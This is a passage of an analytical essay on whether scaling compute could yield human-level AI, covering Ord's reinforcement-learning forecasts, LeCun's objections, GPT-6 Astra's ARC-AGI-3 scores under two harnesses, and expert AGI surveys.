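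In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" but only a little in 2026, so the strong models of 2026 are not evidence against his forecast. He thought developers still had room for about two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. He also allowed that someone might find a new way to use computation, and guessed that scaling would be perhaps half as important as it had been.

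The weakest step is the comparison of slopes. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to infer the scale from their spacing. The slope might also differ for other tests or better training methods. Ord found a similar pattern in later OpenAI models, but other companies publish too little to show whether it holds for their models. The argument is strongest against the strong claim, which doesn't allow for better training methods.

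Ord also points out that reinforcement learning works mainly where a program can check the answers and companies care enough to do a lot of training. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, usually cover such tasks, so they may overstate progress on everything else.

### Seeing and acting

LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He thinks machines need to learn how the world works from data like the child's, and that predicting words won't teach them.

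The comparison exaggerates how much a child learns from sight, because one moment looks much like the next, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent as others. LeCun may still be right that models need a better way to learn from video.

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an online forum post, argues against the strong claim on the grounds that models can't learn from video nearly as well as language models learn from text, and that a shortage of compute or data isn't the reason. A rough calculation supports this. At 256 tokens per frame and 24 frames a second, 16,000 hours of video comes to about 350 billion tokens. Chinchilla trained on four times as many tokens of text in 2022. Developers can therefore process as much video as a small child sees, so if models learn little from it, the method is probably at fault.

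How much this matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. A robot that cooks in an unfamiliar kitchen has to see well, but accounting software mostly has to read documents and screens. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls Astra the world's best model at using a computer, which usually involves interpreting images of the screen. That is the company's own claim, but models have clearly learned some useful vision.

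The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) argues in the robotics chapter of its 2025 report on the state of the field that an agent can't learn to make decisions by passively watching video or reading text, because it never finds out what its own actions do. AAAI (2025) adds that an agent with a body can test its ideas about cause and effect, though a body isn't strictly necessary. Reinforcement learning in simulated worlds gives a model some of the same opportunity. If developers already use it, more computation can supply more of this experience, but only of worlds that somebody has built.

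### Errors in long tasks

LeCun has also argued that language models must become unreliable in long answers. If each token has a chance e of being a fatal mistake, and mistakes are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens has none is

(1 − e)^n

If a machine makes an average of one mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

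Results from 2026 show that this formula leaves out a writer's ability to find and fix its own mistakes. The Claude agents that translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about six billion tokens. Even with only one fatal mistake per billion tokens, the formula would have given them a 0.25 per cent chance of success. They succeeded because Lean detected their mistakes and they corrected them.

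This result partly supports Marcus, because Lean is a symbolic program, which means it works with explicit facts and rules. He has long argued that larger networks will go on inventing facts and making reasoning mistakes, and he thinks they need help from symbolic methods. AAAI asked researchers how much symbolic AI a system would need to reason at human level, and 61.8 per cent of those who answered said at least half. But in this case the agents wrote the symbolic proofs themselves, which is more than many critics expected of a language model.

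Tasks without a reliable checker are harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, the model would complete a forty-hour job only about 6 per cent of the time, and would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about eight minutes.

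Real failures are less evenly spread, and a user can check the work at each stage. But an employer handing over a whole week's work needs a much lower error rate. AAAI reports that most scientists doubt that anyone will soon stop AI systems from making false statements. The remedies it lists are further training, looking up documents, checking the output and using simpler models. More computation can make some of these more practical, but someone still has to build them.

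### Learning after deployment

A new employee gradually learns how the office works, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on whatever text its software supplies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists this inability to learn continuously among the faults the AAAI panel identified. The panel also mentioned poor long-term planning and the lack of an organised memory for past events.

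More hardware could provide part of what is missing for human-level AI by letting a model reread its whole history. If an office worker reads, hears and says 50,000 tokens a day, that comes to 12.5 million in a working year. With a key-value cache like that of Llama 2 70B, storing them would take about 4,200 GB, the memory of 52 H100s. Newer methods that make the cache ten times smaller would reduce this to about five H100s.

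A model with all that text in memory might still fail to use it well. It would have to notice, for example, that a remark in March explains a complaint in November, and models trained only on shorter texts may not learn to do this. Having the text in memory also may not give the model new skills, just as rereading a diary doesn't teach someone a skill the way practice does. More hardware can therefore store the text, but it is not clear that present methods would let a model learn from it as a person learns from experience.

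### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games without instructions to test whether a system can learn something new while it works. The player has to explore, discover the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation that runs the test defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

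The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100.

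| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

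The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster and used 49 per cent fewer tokens. Better software therefore raised the score and also provided the kind of speedup people often expect from faster chips.

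OpenAI had already seen this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company was puzzled when Sol scored badly on the test after solving open problems in mathematics. Sol's scores tripled when OpenAI enabled settings that kept its reasoning and condensed its conversations. It then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Someone who judged Sol by its original score would have concluded that it lacked an ability it partly had.

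On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, an eightfold rise. Many people instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9 per cent Astra reached on a different harness, though TNW notes that Sol's came from the Standard one. The scores don't show how much of the rise came from extra training compute. In versions of its announcement in other languages, OpenAI credits years of research as well as investment in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Astra is therefore much better evidence that more hardware helps than that hardware alone would reach human-level AI.

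Astra's results are also evidence against some sceptics. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people to learn a game. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who finished each level as the human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Astra described the games in its own compact notation, which it used to track objects and plan its moves.

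In a separate trial, Astra could write and run programs. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' movements. The people in the human study had no such tools, so comparing their results with Astra's would be unfair. But the trial shows that a language model can build some of the symbolic machinery that Marcus says such models lack.

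ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, while real work often has neither. The test also doesn't show whether Astra could retain knowledge for months, because Astra kept everything it learned about a game in its notes and reasoning, not its weights.

Price is another difference. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts. Cheaper hardware would reduce this difference.

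### AI systems as researchers

More hardware could also help by running AI systems that do AI research. This is a version of the weaker claim, because such systems would change the methods. Some experts expect them to cause an explosion in what AI can do, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit them.

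Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 large experiments a month. If it gains a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, it can still run only 1,000. It could instead run 100,000 experiments, each a hundredth the size, but these might miss the best ideas if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some advantages appear only at large scale.

Good researchers could partly work around this problem. By testing an idea at several small sizes, they can sometimes see its advantage growing with size and extrapolate. Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments. Forethought's formula gives no definite estimate of how much a shortage of chips would slow them, because the result depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which nobody has measured well.

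AI's success in mathematics doesn't settle the question either. A mathematician can often find a proof just by thinking, and the proof assistant Lean can check it on an ordinary computer. But a laboratory may need thousands of chips for weeks to test whether a new training method works at full scale. An AI system that excels at mathematics could therefore still spend much of its time waiting for results when doing AI research.

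### What experts expect

AAAI surveyed researchers for its 2025 report and received 475 responses. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76 per cent said unlikely or very unlikely. This is close to asking whether more hardware alone would reach human-level AI, but the question doesn't define "current AI approaches", so a researcher who thought models needed one small improvement could have given the same answer as one who thought the whole field was on the wrong track.

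The result also depends on who answered. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, where people have more access to the largest computers. About a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and just over 55 per cent answered the questions about reasoning, so the 76 per cent may describe far fewer than 475 people. The report appeared in March 2025, long before Astra.

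The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Of the 277 experts who took part in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy research organisations.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

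- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can do at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80 per cent, with a date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians suggests a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050, but this is only a rough estimate. It is also not entirely clear what the forecasts mean, because a footnote in the institute's article defines AGI differently, as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

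These forecasts are about the weaker claim, because the panel was predicting what will happen if research continues. Hardware also matters to the forecasts because of their condition on cost. A machine that cost 27,000 times as much as a person, like the slow machine at Astra's hourly cost, would not count as AGI however good its work was. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49 per cent a year, hardware alone would cut that machine's cost to five times a person's in about 22 years.

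An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objects that an earlier question made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The AGI question avoids this by letting each person give a probability and a date. A median can still hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

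Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too cautious. When the 2026 survey opened, the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80 per cent success took a human expert 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed, and eight hours is only 1.4 doublings above that.

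Murphy and colleagues also report that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These seven famous mathematical problems include the Riemann Hypothesis. If the experts thought every year equally likely, 60 per cent over fifteen years means about 6 per cent a year. Alpöge and Claude's proof came about a year later. Together with the result for Mythos, it suggests that the experts underestimated progress in mathematics and software, though it doesn't prove them wrong, since unlikely things happen. Programs can check many of the answers in both fields, and Ord expects reinforcement learning to work best where they can. Most of the occupations in the institute's definition of AGI have no such checker.
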